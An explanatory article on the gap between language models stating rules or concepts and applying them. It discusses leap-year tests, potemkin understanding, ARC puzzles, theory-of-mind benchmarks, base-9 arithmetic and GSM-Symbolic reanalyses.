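# Stating rules and applying them: how language models differ at the two tasks

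## What it means to state a rule and to apply it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people often ask them about rules, such as when a year gets an extra day, whether a contract is binding, or how a knight moves. Sometimes people ask for the rule itself, and sometimes they describe a case and ask what the rule implies for it. A model that can state a rule does not always apply it correctly, even when the rule is simple and most people would expect anyone who can state it to be able to apply it. The size of this gap differs between models and between ways of using them.

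### How a language model learns and answers

A language model learns rules through training rather than having them written in by hand. The model is a neural network, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the network, which predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A model that can recite the leap-year rule learned it through these adjustments, from the many pages that state it.

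Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is correct or whether a program works. Training with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It matters for rules because a model that states the right formula and then miscalculates gets no reward for the formula.

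A user's question reaches the model as a prompt, the text that the model has to continue. The model can answer straight away or first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which produced such steps by including a few worked examples in the prompt. Developers have since trained models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought without being prompted to, and these are called reasoning models. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then gave a forced explanation of each line, even though it noted that sugar is white. The reasoning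 model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before it settled on the coffee bean. Bengio and colleagues also point out that longer chains don't guarantee a correct answer, because they can be irrelevant or circular. Some systems add tool use, which means that the model can run code or other software while it works, for example to do arithmetic.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Because language models are trained on much of the internet, a benchmark's questions or answers may have been in the training data. This problem is called contamination, and it means that a high score may reflect memory. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination.

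### The leap-year rule

In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Current models state this rule without trouble. Applying it to the year 2100 takes three checks. The year is divisible by 4, so it could be a leap year. It is also divisible by 100, so the exception applies. It is not divisible by 400, so 2100 is not a leap year and its February has 28 days.

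Recall is producing a rule, definition or answer that the model has met in training. Application is working out what a rule implies for a particular case. If a model correctly answers that 2100 is not a leap year, it could have done either. The year 2100 is the next one that is divisible by 4 but is not a leap year, so many calendars and programming tutorials mention it, and a model can learn the answer along with the rule.

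Training data also contain worked applications, which makes stating a rule and applying it even harder to separate. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces an item from CoT-Collection, a set of questions with written-out reasoning for training models. The item states the full leap-year rule, asks about the year 1610, and gives the answer with the reasoning (1610 is not divisible by 4). A model trained on many such items has practised applying the rule, at least on ordinary years.

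One remedy is a novel case, meaning a case whose answer the model is unlikely to have met, such as whether the year 38,300 is a leap year. (It is not, because it is divisible by 100 but not by 400.) Another is an altered rule, meaning a familiar rule that the tester has changed on purpose so that the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 300. Then 2100 is a leap year, because it is 7 times 300, and a model that answers from memory instead of applying the rule as stated gets it wrong.

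The tester still has to choose the years with some care, as a few of them show:

| Year | Familiar rule (400) | Altered rule (300) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | leap year | common year |
| 2024 | leap year | leap year |
| 2100 | common year | leap year |
| 2200 | common year | common year |
| 2400 | leap year | leap year |

The two rules disagree only about years divisible by 300 or 400 but not both, and there are five of those in every 1,200 years. A model that ignored the alteration would therefore score 99.6 per cent on years drawn at random, and its examiner would conclude that it follows new rules almost perfectly. Even a program that always answers "common year" is right about the familiar calendar about three times out of four, since 303 years in every 400 are common years.

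A model can get a question right by luck when there are few possible answers, as with whether a year is a leap year, which has only two. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached the correct answer to a school maths problem, and found only one that used faulty reasoning. They attributed this to the free-response format, in which so many wrong numbers are possible that a model rarely reaches the right one by accident. They warned that this does not hold for tasks where the model picks from a short list.

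### Four steps, and what goes wrong at each

Applying a rule can be divided into retrieving it, recognizing that it governs the case, matching the case to its terms, and carrying out its instructions. This division is a way to classify errors, and a network does not necessarily perform four separate operations internally. If it recalls a memorized answer about whether 2100 is a leap year, it may perform none of them.

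When retrieval fails, a model recalls the wrong rule or only part of the right one. A model that works from "every fourth year is a leap year" will call 2100 a leap year, even though it applies that rule correctly. Researchers can exclude ignorance as a cause of error with a rule-supplied test, which states the rule in the prompt. Even then, a model may fall back on the version it knows, for example by reading "300" in the prompt and proceeding as if it said "400".

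The second step, recognizing whether a rule applies, is easy to overlook because so many test questions do it for the examinee. "Is 2100 a leap year?" mentions leap years, so the examinee knows which rule to use. "How many days are there from 1 February to 1 March 2100?" does not, and a model that incorrectly answers 29 may still be able to recite the whole rule when asked. It has failed to notice that the rule was relevant. The opposite mistake is to use the rule where it doesn't apply. Under the Gregorian rule, 1500 would not be a leap year, but it was one in Europe because the Gregorian calendar dates from 1582 and the older Julian calendar made every fourth year a leap year.

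Matching the case to the rule's terms means identifying which facts the rule applies to. The leap-year rule applies to the number of a year, but a question may instead describe the year as "the last year of the twentieth century". That is 2000, a leap year, and anyone who takes it to be 1999 will apply the rule correctly to the wrong number. This step is usually trivial with calendars, but much less so when a rule uses terms like "reasonable care" or "a vehicle" and someone has to decide whether the facts fit them.

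The last step is execution. A model can get a division wrong, forget the exception halfway, or reach the correct result and then report a different one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the third error. The researchers asked Google's Gemini whether the day of the United States' founding fell in a leap year or a normal year. The model gave the date as 1776, noted that it is divisible by 4 and is not a century year, and concluded that it was a leap year. In the next sentence, it wrote that the founding "was in a normal year". Retrieval, relevance and matching were all correct, and the error came after the model had reached the right result.

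That is a single reply, and The Decoder's article on the work, *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, reported that the result did not hold across models. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two reasoning models of 2025, answered the same question correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, got it wrong without displaying a chain of thought, so there is no way to tell which step failed. Written steps help locate an error, but only imperfectly. Zhao and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers falsified or removed steps from a model's chain of thought and the final answer often stayed the same. In those cases, the visible reasoning cannot have determined the answer.

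### Knowing that, knowing how, and inert knowledge

Philosophers and teachers worried about this gap in people long before language models existed. The best-known treatment is Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), which imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, can recite them on demand, and still plays badly. Ryle's explanation is close to the first three steps of application. The right maxim may not occur to the opponent when he needs it, he may not see that it is the appropriate one, or he may not see how to apply it.

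Ryle argued that more information would not be enough to help the player, using a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further statement, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and recites it with the rest, but still does not see, and adding more such statements would not help. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different in kind from knowing that something is the case, and that to know a rule is to be able to act on it. Philosophers still dispute whether the two kinds of knowledge differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. Ryle's opponents hold that know-how is knowledge of facts, and many of them add that one must grasp the facts in a specially practical way. Otherwise, a learner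 who watches a swimmer and correctly believes that this is a way to swim would count as knowing how to swim, even though he might drown. The dispute matters little for testing a model, because neither side thinks that reciting a rule is enough to show that one knows how to apply it.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between declarative knowledge, which a person can put into words, and procedural knowledge, which a person shows by performing a task. In the account of skill learning that Paul Fitts and John Anderson developed, which *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) takes up, a learner starts by slowly following explicit instructions. Practice then turns the instructions into routines of the form "if this condition holds, do that", which the learner can carry out quickly without reciting them. There is no reason to expect a language model to learn the stated rule before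 the skill, because its training data mixes statements of the rule with worked cases, and the model can absorb one better than the other.

In a 1916 address to mathematics teachers, reprinted in *The Aims of Education* (Whitehead, 1929), the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead attacked "inert ideas", ideas that are taken in by pupils "without being utilised, or tested, or thrown into fresh combinations". His example is a child who has learned from a textbook to solve quadratic equations. The child can solve them easily but sees no connection between them and the rest of life, and so is unlikely to think of using them when a problem calls for it. In terms of the four steps, the weakness lies near the beginning. Whitehead also criticised books that let a student "learn by heart all the questions likely to be asked" in an examination, which is essentially the same problem as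 contamination.

People also show a gap between stating a rule and applying it, so finding one in a language model is no great discovery. Researchers need to measure how large the gap is and where it occurs. A person's clear explanation is decent evidence of skill, and everyday life depends on this. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that people use the concept of understanding as a shortcut. Since nobody can watch a doctor or a pilot handle every possible situation, people look for signs of understanding and infer from them that the person will remain competent in unfamiliar conditions. The inference can fail, but someone who fluently explains the leap-year rule, including its exception, will seldom get 2100 wrong. A model may have seen that explanation thousands of times in training, so its fluency is weaker evidence that it can apply the rule to the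 year 38,300, or to a calendar that uses 300 in place of 400.

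## Defining a concept and then using it

One way to test a model's fluent explanation of a concept is to have the model use the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests of seven models on 32 concepts. In the opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it tried to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and then seemed to recognize the mistake. The researchers call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which are facades with nothing behind them. They argue that no person would give this combination of answers, and that exams written for people may therefore be poor tests of what a model understands.

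### Why an exam for people can mislead about a model

An examiner can usually tell from a few answers whether a pupil has understood a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of systematic ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

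In the formal version, *X* is the set of all strings of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each string in *X* as 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Exactly one interpretation, *c*, is correct. *H* is the set of interpretations that people can hold, which contains *c* and every human misunderstanding. A keystone is a minimal set of strings *S* such that only *c*, among the interpretations in *H*, agrees with *c* on all of *S*. A person who judges every string in the keystone correctly must therefore have understood the concept.

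Suppose, for example, that people misunderstand the leap-year rule in only two ways. Some think every fourth year is a leap year, so they get 1900 wrong. Others think every fourth year is one except for century years, so they get 2000 wrong. The years 1900 and 2000 together are then a keystone, though neither is enough alone. A model that has memorized the answers for 1900 and 2000 but treats every other century year as a leap year would pass a test on both years without having the rule. An examiner would have no reason to check for that misunderstanding, because people don't have it.

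Let *L* be the set of interpretations that models can hold. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *c* on the whole keystone but differs from *c* somewhere else, and each string on which it differs is a potemkin. If every interpretation in *L* is also in *H*, an exam that works for people also works for models. A single model with potemkin understanding shows that the keystone is not a valid test of models.

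The argument holds, but it doesn't establish which sets of questions are keystones, because that depends on which mistakes people make. Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone for each concept, on the grounds that we trust someone who can define a haiku to understand haikus. That trust is sometimes misplaced. Ryle's chess pupil could recite every maxim and still played badly, and students often memorize definitions for exams. If people also define concepts they cannot use, a definition is not a keystone, and a model that does the same is not failing in an especially inhuman way.

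The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They simulated larger keystones, in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly to pass. They then counted a model that passed as understanding the concept if it answered ten more such questions correctly. The larger keystones brought only modest gains. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that classifies 90 per cent of examples correctly would meet it only about 35 per cent of the time.

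### Thirty-two concepts and seven models

Twelve of the concepts were literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Only DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions to be correct. They scored a model's use of a concept only if the model had defined it correctly.

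The models had to use each concept in three kinds of task. In the classification task, they decided whether something was an example of the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so they were new to the models. Economics PhD students wrote the games. The cases for the biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, each classified by the majority verdict of three psychologists. In the generation task, the models produced an example under constraints, such as a passage about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it qualified or stopped qualifying, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

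The potemkin rate is the share of application questions that a model fails on concepts it has defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the rate for classification, so the plain error rate there was about 28 per cent.

Doubling the error rate corrects for guessing. Each classification question has two possible answers, so a model that picks at random still gets half the questions right. Suppose that a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random for the rest. Its error rate is *e* = (1 − *k*)/2, so 2*e* = 1 − *k*, which is the share it guesses. For questions with *n* options, the same reasoning gives 1 − *k* = *e* × *n*/(*n* − 1), so the multiplier for four options is 4/3. On this reading, the models answered 45 per cent of the questions without guessing and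 guessed on the other 55 per cent.

This standard correction makes the tasks easier to compare, because a model can classify an example correctly by luck but can't write a Shakespearean sonnet that way. It assumes that a model either can identify the answer or picks one at random. A model that picks the wrong answer more often than chance can get a rate above 1. A reader who takes 0.55 as a plain error rate will think that the models misclassified most of the examples, when they classified nearly three-quarters correctly.

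The paper's captions mention rescaling only for classification, and the detailed results confirm that the figures for generating and editing were not doubled. Halving those two as well would wrongly put their error rates at 20 per cent instead of 40. In game theory, each model generated one answer for each of nine concepts, and Gemini's error rate was 1.00. If that were a doubled figure, Gemini would have failed on four and a half answers. Its rate for editing examples of psychological biases was 0.09, or one failure in eleven, and halving it would leave half a failure.

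Averaging the seven models within each field, with the classification figures halved, gives these error rates:

| Field | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The differences between fields are too large to be explained by one general gap between defining a concept and using it. In game theory, the models recognized most examples but could seldom construct one. The prompts' exact constraints probably explain much of this difficulty. One prompt asked for a game with a mixed-strategy equilibrium (one in which the players choose at random and neither gains by changing the odds) where a player picks a certain action with a specified probability. Another asked for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those that nobody can improve on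 without making someone else worse off). A model can understand both concepts and still get the arithmetic wrong.

Economics students would also get some of these wrong, and nobody knows how many, because the researchers didn't give the tasks to people. They do show selected model errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. But the claim that potemkins are inhuman depends on how often people fail, which hand-picked examples cannot establish.

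On the biases, the models were worst at classifying. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists on whether a stranger's post showed a bias such as catastrophizing. Psychologists can reasonably disagree about that, so a model's answer could differ from the majority's and still be reasonable. How often one psychologist disagreed with the other two would have been a rough human baseline.

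The overall figures also come from an uneven sample. Of the 791 scored edits, 630 were edits to games, so the 0.40 for editing is mainly a result about game theory. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate for classifying (0.47) but tied for the highest for editing (0.52), so its long chain of thought did not help with every task.

### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but wrong understanding of it, or an inconsistent one. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, they asked the model whether each one was an example. They added o1-mini and o3-mini, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, for a total of nine models. The models' answers were contradictory in about 11 per cent of cases. The published incoherence score, 0.22, is double that rate.

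That average covers very different models. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 per cent. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance. Qwen2-VL made the most errors in classifying and generating but contradicted itself only 6 or 7 per cent of the time, so many of its errors probably came from stable misunderstandings. Measuring consistency is useful because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but for the same reason it cannot show that a model is right.

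The other self-test began with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five new questions about the same concept and answer them. It then wrote a second version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model graded both versions without being told which was which. The researchers counted a potemkin whenever the grade differed from the expected one, which happened 31 per cent of the time. They doubled this figure to 62 per cent, which they describe as a lower bound on the potemkin rate.

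They reason that a model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when answering, if the answer was wrong, or when grading, if the answer was right. The test misses a misunderstanding when the model accepts a wrong answer, so the true rate of misunderstanding is at least as high as the measured rate.

This covers only the answers that were meant to be right. The other half of the test uses answers that the model has deliberately spoiled, and these can add potemkins that don't come from misunderstanding. Suppose a model answers every question perfectly but passes every answer it grades. It will misgrade all the spoiled answers and none of the others, which gives an error rate of 50 per cent and a potemkin rate of 1. The model may also fail to introduce a real error, or introduce one so subtle that an expert could miss it.

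The grader is instructed to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning is completely correct, so a slip in arithmetic can count as a misunderstanding even in an answer meant to be right. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous, since the model wrote them itself. Even if the argument were sound, the bound would apply to the 31 per cent and not to the doubled figure, which relies on the further assumption about guessing.

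The two self-tests also differ on which models do worst. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, but they had two of the three lowest rates in the grading test. Gemini scored 0.09 for incoherence and 0.86 for grading. The 0.62 is best read as a measure of how often models' judgments conflict with their own work, not as a lower bound on the true rate of misunderstanding.

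### Newer models, with rules written as code

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 32 concepts on models from 2026. The closest study is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which transferred the design to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. *PotARCin* tested three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two with public weights (MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5), generally at low reasoning effort.

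Beger and colleagues used 400 public ARC puzzles and wrote 50 new ones. In their study, a definition is a Python program that carries out the rule. The researchers can run this program, which makes it a much better basis for testing than a definition in prose. In separate conversations, the models also had to judge whether new input-output pairs followed the rule, create a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

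Their published counts show how often the models failed at three of these tasks after writing a program that solved the puzzle's own examples:

| Puzzles | Judging a pair | Creating a pair | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| New | 19% | 40% | 30% |

These are plain error rates across all five models. Doubling the first column would be wrong because about 71 per cent of the pairs were invalid, so a model that rejected every pair would misjudge only 29 per cent of them. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4 misjudged 3 per cent of the pairs and MiniMax M2.5 about 17 per cent.

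The models of 2026 could therefore still state a rule correctly and then get a case wrong, particularly when the puzzle was new. Contamination probably explains part of the difference between the rows, since developers have reported training on the public puzzles. But the new puzzles are also harder. The models seldom wrote a correct program for them, so the new-puzzle figures for creating pairs and working backwards are based on 128 attempts each. These rates cannot measure how much models have improved since 2025, because inferring a rule from grids is a different task from recalling what a haiku is.

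Beger and colleagues put more weight on another figure. On the public puzzles, when the program was correct but the model's answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues take this as direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. However, a wrong answer must conflict with a program that is correct in every case, so the two can agree only through some complication, such as a program that solves the puzzle's examples but fails elsewhere. The low agreement therefore adds little information beyond the error rates.

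Because each task began in a new conversation, a model that had written the right program had to work out the rule again before it could judge a pair, and it might fail the next time. To check this, the researchers ran another experiment, repeating the tasks on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed all five. Setting all five tasks once exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, and setting a single task five times did so in 20.2 per cent. Most of the apparent conflict between defining and using would therefore have appeared if the researchers had only repeated a single task. Some of the potemkins reported in 2025 may have the same cause, since that study accepted a single correct definition as proof that a model had the concept.

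### Recognizing a belief and predicting what follows

If a model has to work out a rule again each time, it might do better if it could see its own earlier answer. In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß tested this with beliefs instead of rules in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to someone. Saxena and colleagues distinguish between recognizing a person's belief and using it to predict or evaluate what that person does.

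Their clearest results come from SimpleToM, a dataset of 1,147 very short stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to know about the mould (recognition), whether she will pay for the chips or report them (behaviour), and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable (judgement). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, got 99.4 per cent of the recognition questions right, but 28.9 per cent of the behaviour questions and 26.2 per cent of the judgement questions. Its overall score on these two applied types was 27.5 per cent.

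All of these questions have two options, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The model usually predicted that the character would act on information that only the reader has, as if Mary knew about the mould, so it was not guessing. The correction for guessing does not work here, because doubling the error rate of 72.5 per cent gives 1.45.

Saxena and colleagues tried several remedies. They told the model to think step by step. They gave it an answered behaviour question about a similar story, either in the prompt or as material for a brief round of extra training, which they undid before the next question. They also used a reminder, which puts the model's own answer to the recognition question in the prompt before it answers an applied one. The results for Llama, in per cent, were as follows (the gap is in percentage points):

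| Remedy | Recognition | Behaviour | Judgement | Applied overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 71.9 |
| Extra training | 99.2 | 37.1 | 26.4 | 31.8 | 67.4 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 100.0 | 32.7 | 38.3 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| Answered example in prompt | 99.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 | 40.0 | 59.4 |
| Reminder | 99.2 | 63.2 | 34.0 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Reminder and extra training | 99.8 | 69.7 | 33.7 | 51.7 | 48.1 |

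The reminder contains only what the model could already produce, yet it more than doubles the score on behaviour. Much of the failure must therefore have come from not using a known fact to answer the question. Of the four steps, this is closest to failing to recognize that a rule governs the case. It explains only part of the problem, because even the best combination closes only a third of the gap and leaves the model at about the level of a coin flip. The answered example raised the score on behaviour but lowered it on judgement, so the model probably learned something narrower from it than a general lesson about using beliefs.

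Part of the gap may also come from the wording of the questions. In each story, the character doesn't know a key fact, so the right answer to the recognition question is "no" and the right answer to the judgement question is "reasonable". A model that tended to give negative answers would do very well on recognition and very badly on judgement. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 100 per cent on recognition and 3.1 per cent on judgement. A tendency towards negative answers cannot explain Llama's errors about behaviour, where both options are actions.

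The gap on SimpleToM was 63.6 points for GPT-oss-20B and 21.0 for Qwen-2.5-7B, the third model in the study. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, the gaps ranged from 8.5 points to −0.8 for GPT-oss-20B, which did slightly better on the applied questions. On DynToM, which follows characters' mental states through five scenes, Llama had a gap of 13.7 points, but Qwen did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. The small gaps on these two datasets don't indicate skill, because no model reached 50 per cent on the recognition questions in either. The questions also have different numbers of options, so differences in the chance of guessing correctly can widen or narrow a gap.

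DynToM also shows that reminding models of the relevant facts is not enough for them to work out how a character's beliefs have changed. Even with a table of the correct mental states for every scene, the best model answered only 42.2 per cent of the questions correctly.

All three models were small (7 to 20 billion weights), and in the basic condition they wrote no reasoning before answering. Larger models have shown the same pattern in the past. SimpleToM, which Saxena and colleagues cite, found that leading models scored above 95 per cent on recognition but below 50 per cent on behaviour, and that a reminder raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent. Reasoning models may well do better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that changes to the wording or the task disrupted reasoning models less than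 they disrupted other models. They attribute this to more reliable ways of finding the right answer, and doubt that the models have acquired a new kind of social reasoning. They did not set out to compare recognition with application, so the size of that gap in the strongest models of late 2026 remains unknown.

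## Mathematics and physics problems that memory cannot answer

Mathematics and physics are good subjects for distinguishing recall from application, because a sum has one right answer and a tester can easily change the rules behind it. By contrast, whether a character in a story behaved reasonably is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers have changed the rules of arithmetic, rewritten well-known problems, and set calculations whose answers nobody had published. Models have improved a great deal at such tests since 2023, especially on the hardest problems.

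### Adding in base 9

In base 10, each column is worth ten times the one to its right. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right, so "27" means two nines and seven ones, or twenty-five. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, we first add 7 and 2 in the right-hand column. They make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so we again write 0 and carry 1, which gives 100. In base 10, the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81, or nine nines. Someone who adds 27 and 62 as if they were base-10 numbers will answer 89.

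Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. The prompt named the base, and the models answered either directly or after an instruction to think step by step. In a separate comprehension check, they had to give the number that follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 scored as follows, in per cent:

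| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. The other models, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, did much worse, and none reached 10 per cent accuracy in base 9.

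About a quarter of two-digit sums in base 9 need no carrying. Their written answers are the same in base 10 (23 + 45 is 68 in both), so a model that ignored the base would get them right. When Claude answered directly, it scored 99.8 per cent in base 10 and 0.2 per cent in base 9, so Wu and colleagues evidently left these sums out.

The results across bases suggest that familiarity matters. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Changing the compass directions had a similar effect. GPT-4 placed objects correctly on a map 98 per cent of the time under the normal directions, 71 per cent with north and south swapped, and 23 per cent with east and west swapped. Wu and colleagues point out that some programming libraries draw the vertical axis upside down, so a model's training data may have included the north–south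 swap.

GPT-4 could do better in base 9 than its low scores suggested. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent, and the gap to base 10 shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. Wu and colleagues stress the remaining gap because the gains were levelling off. But a model that had only memorized decimal sums could not have learned so much from 16 examples. They accept this, and describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

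Changing the base can also make a sum a little harder in itself, since sums in base 9 sometimes run to an extra digit and base 11 needs an extra symbol. This can hardly explain a gap of 60 points, but Wu and colleagues tested only models, so they did not measure how much the change would lower people's scores. They suppose that people would adapt given enough time. The gap was also smaller on some of their other tasks. On logic problems with premises rewritten to contradict common sense, GPT-4's score fell only from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent.

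Later models handle unfamiliar bases much better. In a small test in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem, whatever the base. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, made large gains on other unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. However, o1 was still more accurate on the common versions and wrote shorter chains of thought for them.

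Part of the improvement may come from having room to work out the answer in more than one way. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces attempts by small reasoning models to add 66 and 50 in base 7. One way is to add the columns and carry at seven, which gives 146. Another is to convert the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, add those to get 83, and convert back, which gives the same answer. A model that uses the second method still applies the definition of base 7, even though it adds in base 10.

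*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for eight open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. This was a rule-supplied test, since the base-7 prompts explained when to carry. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. The models solved every base-10 addition at least once, but on average a model failed all 32 attempts at 40 per cent of the base-7 multiplications.

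Those two figures differ in the operation as well as the base, so they don't measure the effect of an unfamiliar base alone. The attempts at base-7 multiplication also averaged 7,391 tokens against a limit of 10,240, and some probably failed because they reached the limit. The experiment shows more clearly that a model can be very unreliable even when it finds a correct answer within 32 attempts. On three-digit additions in base 7, the smallest model got 8 per cent right at the first attempt and 98 per cent within 32. It could apply the rule, but a user who asked once would usually have got a wrong answer. The experiment did not include the strongest closed models of 2026.

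### School problems with new names and numbers

A tester can change the problem instead of the rule. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems published in 2021, was for some years the standard test of arithmetic reasoning. Because the problems are public, models may have been trained on them.

The most direct check is to write new problems of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for the GSM8K benchmark with a new set called GSM1k. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to show larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorized some of the text. But the leading models showed little or no drop, and even the most overfitted models could solve many of the new problems.

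*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with slots for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A problem in which Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and uses 5 might become one in which Omar buys 7 boxes of 8 and uses 9. The method is the same, so a model that understands the first problem should also solve the second. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the paper took this as a sign that the models do not reason logically.

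In May 2026, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all open-weight. Since the original set has only 100 problems, a few lucky or unlucky answers can move a score by several points. The 50 versions of a template also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 50 unrelated problems would. The researchers allowed for both by modelling the chance of a correct answer as

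log-odds(correct) = *a* + *bV* + *u*,

where *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and *u* is a separate adjustment for how hard each template is. If new versions are harder for a model, *b* is negative. They found a statistically significant effect in only 8 of the 20 models.

They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. To account for this, they added a term for the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem, which rises by about 1 for each extra digit. With this term included, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for half of the eight models. These models may have been worse at arithmetic with larger numbers, a failure of execution that has little to do with recognizing a familiar text.

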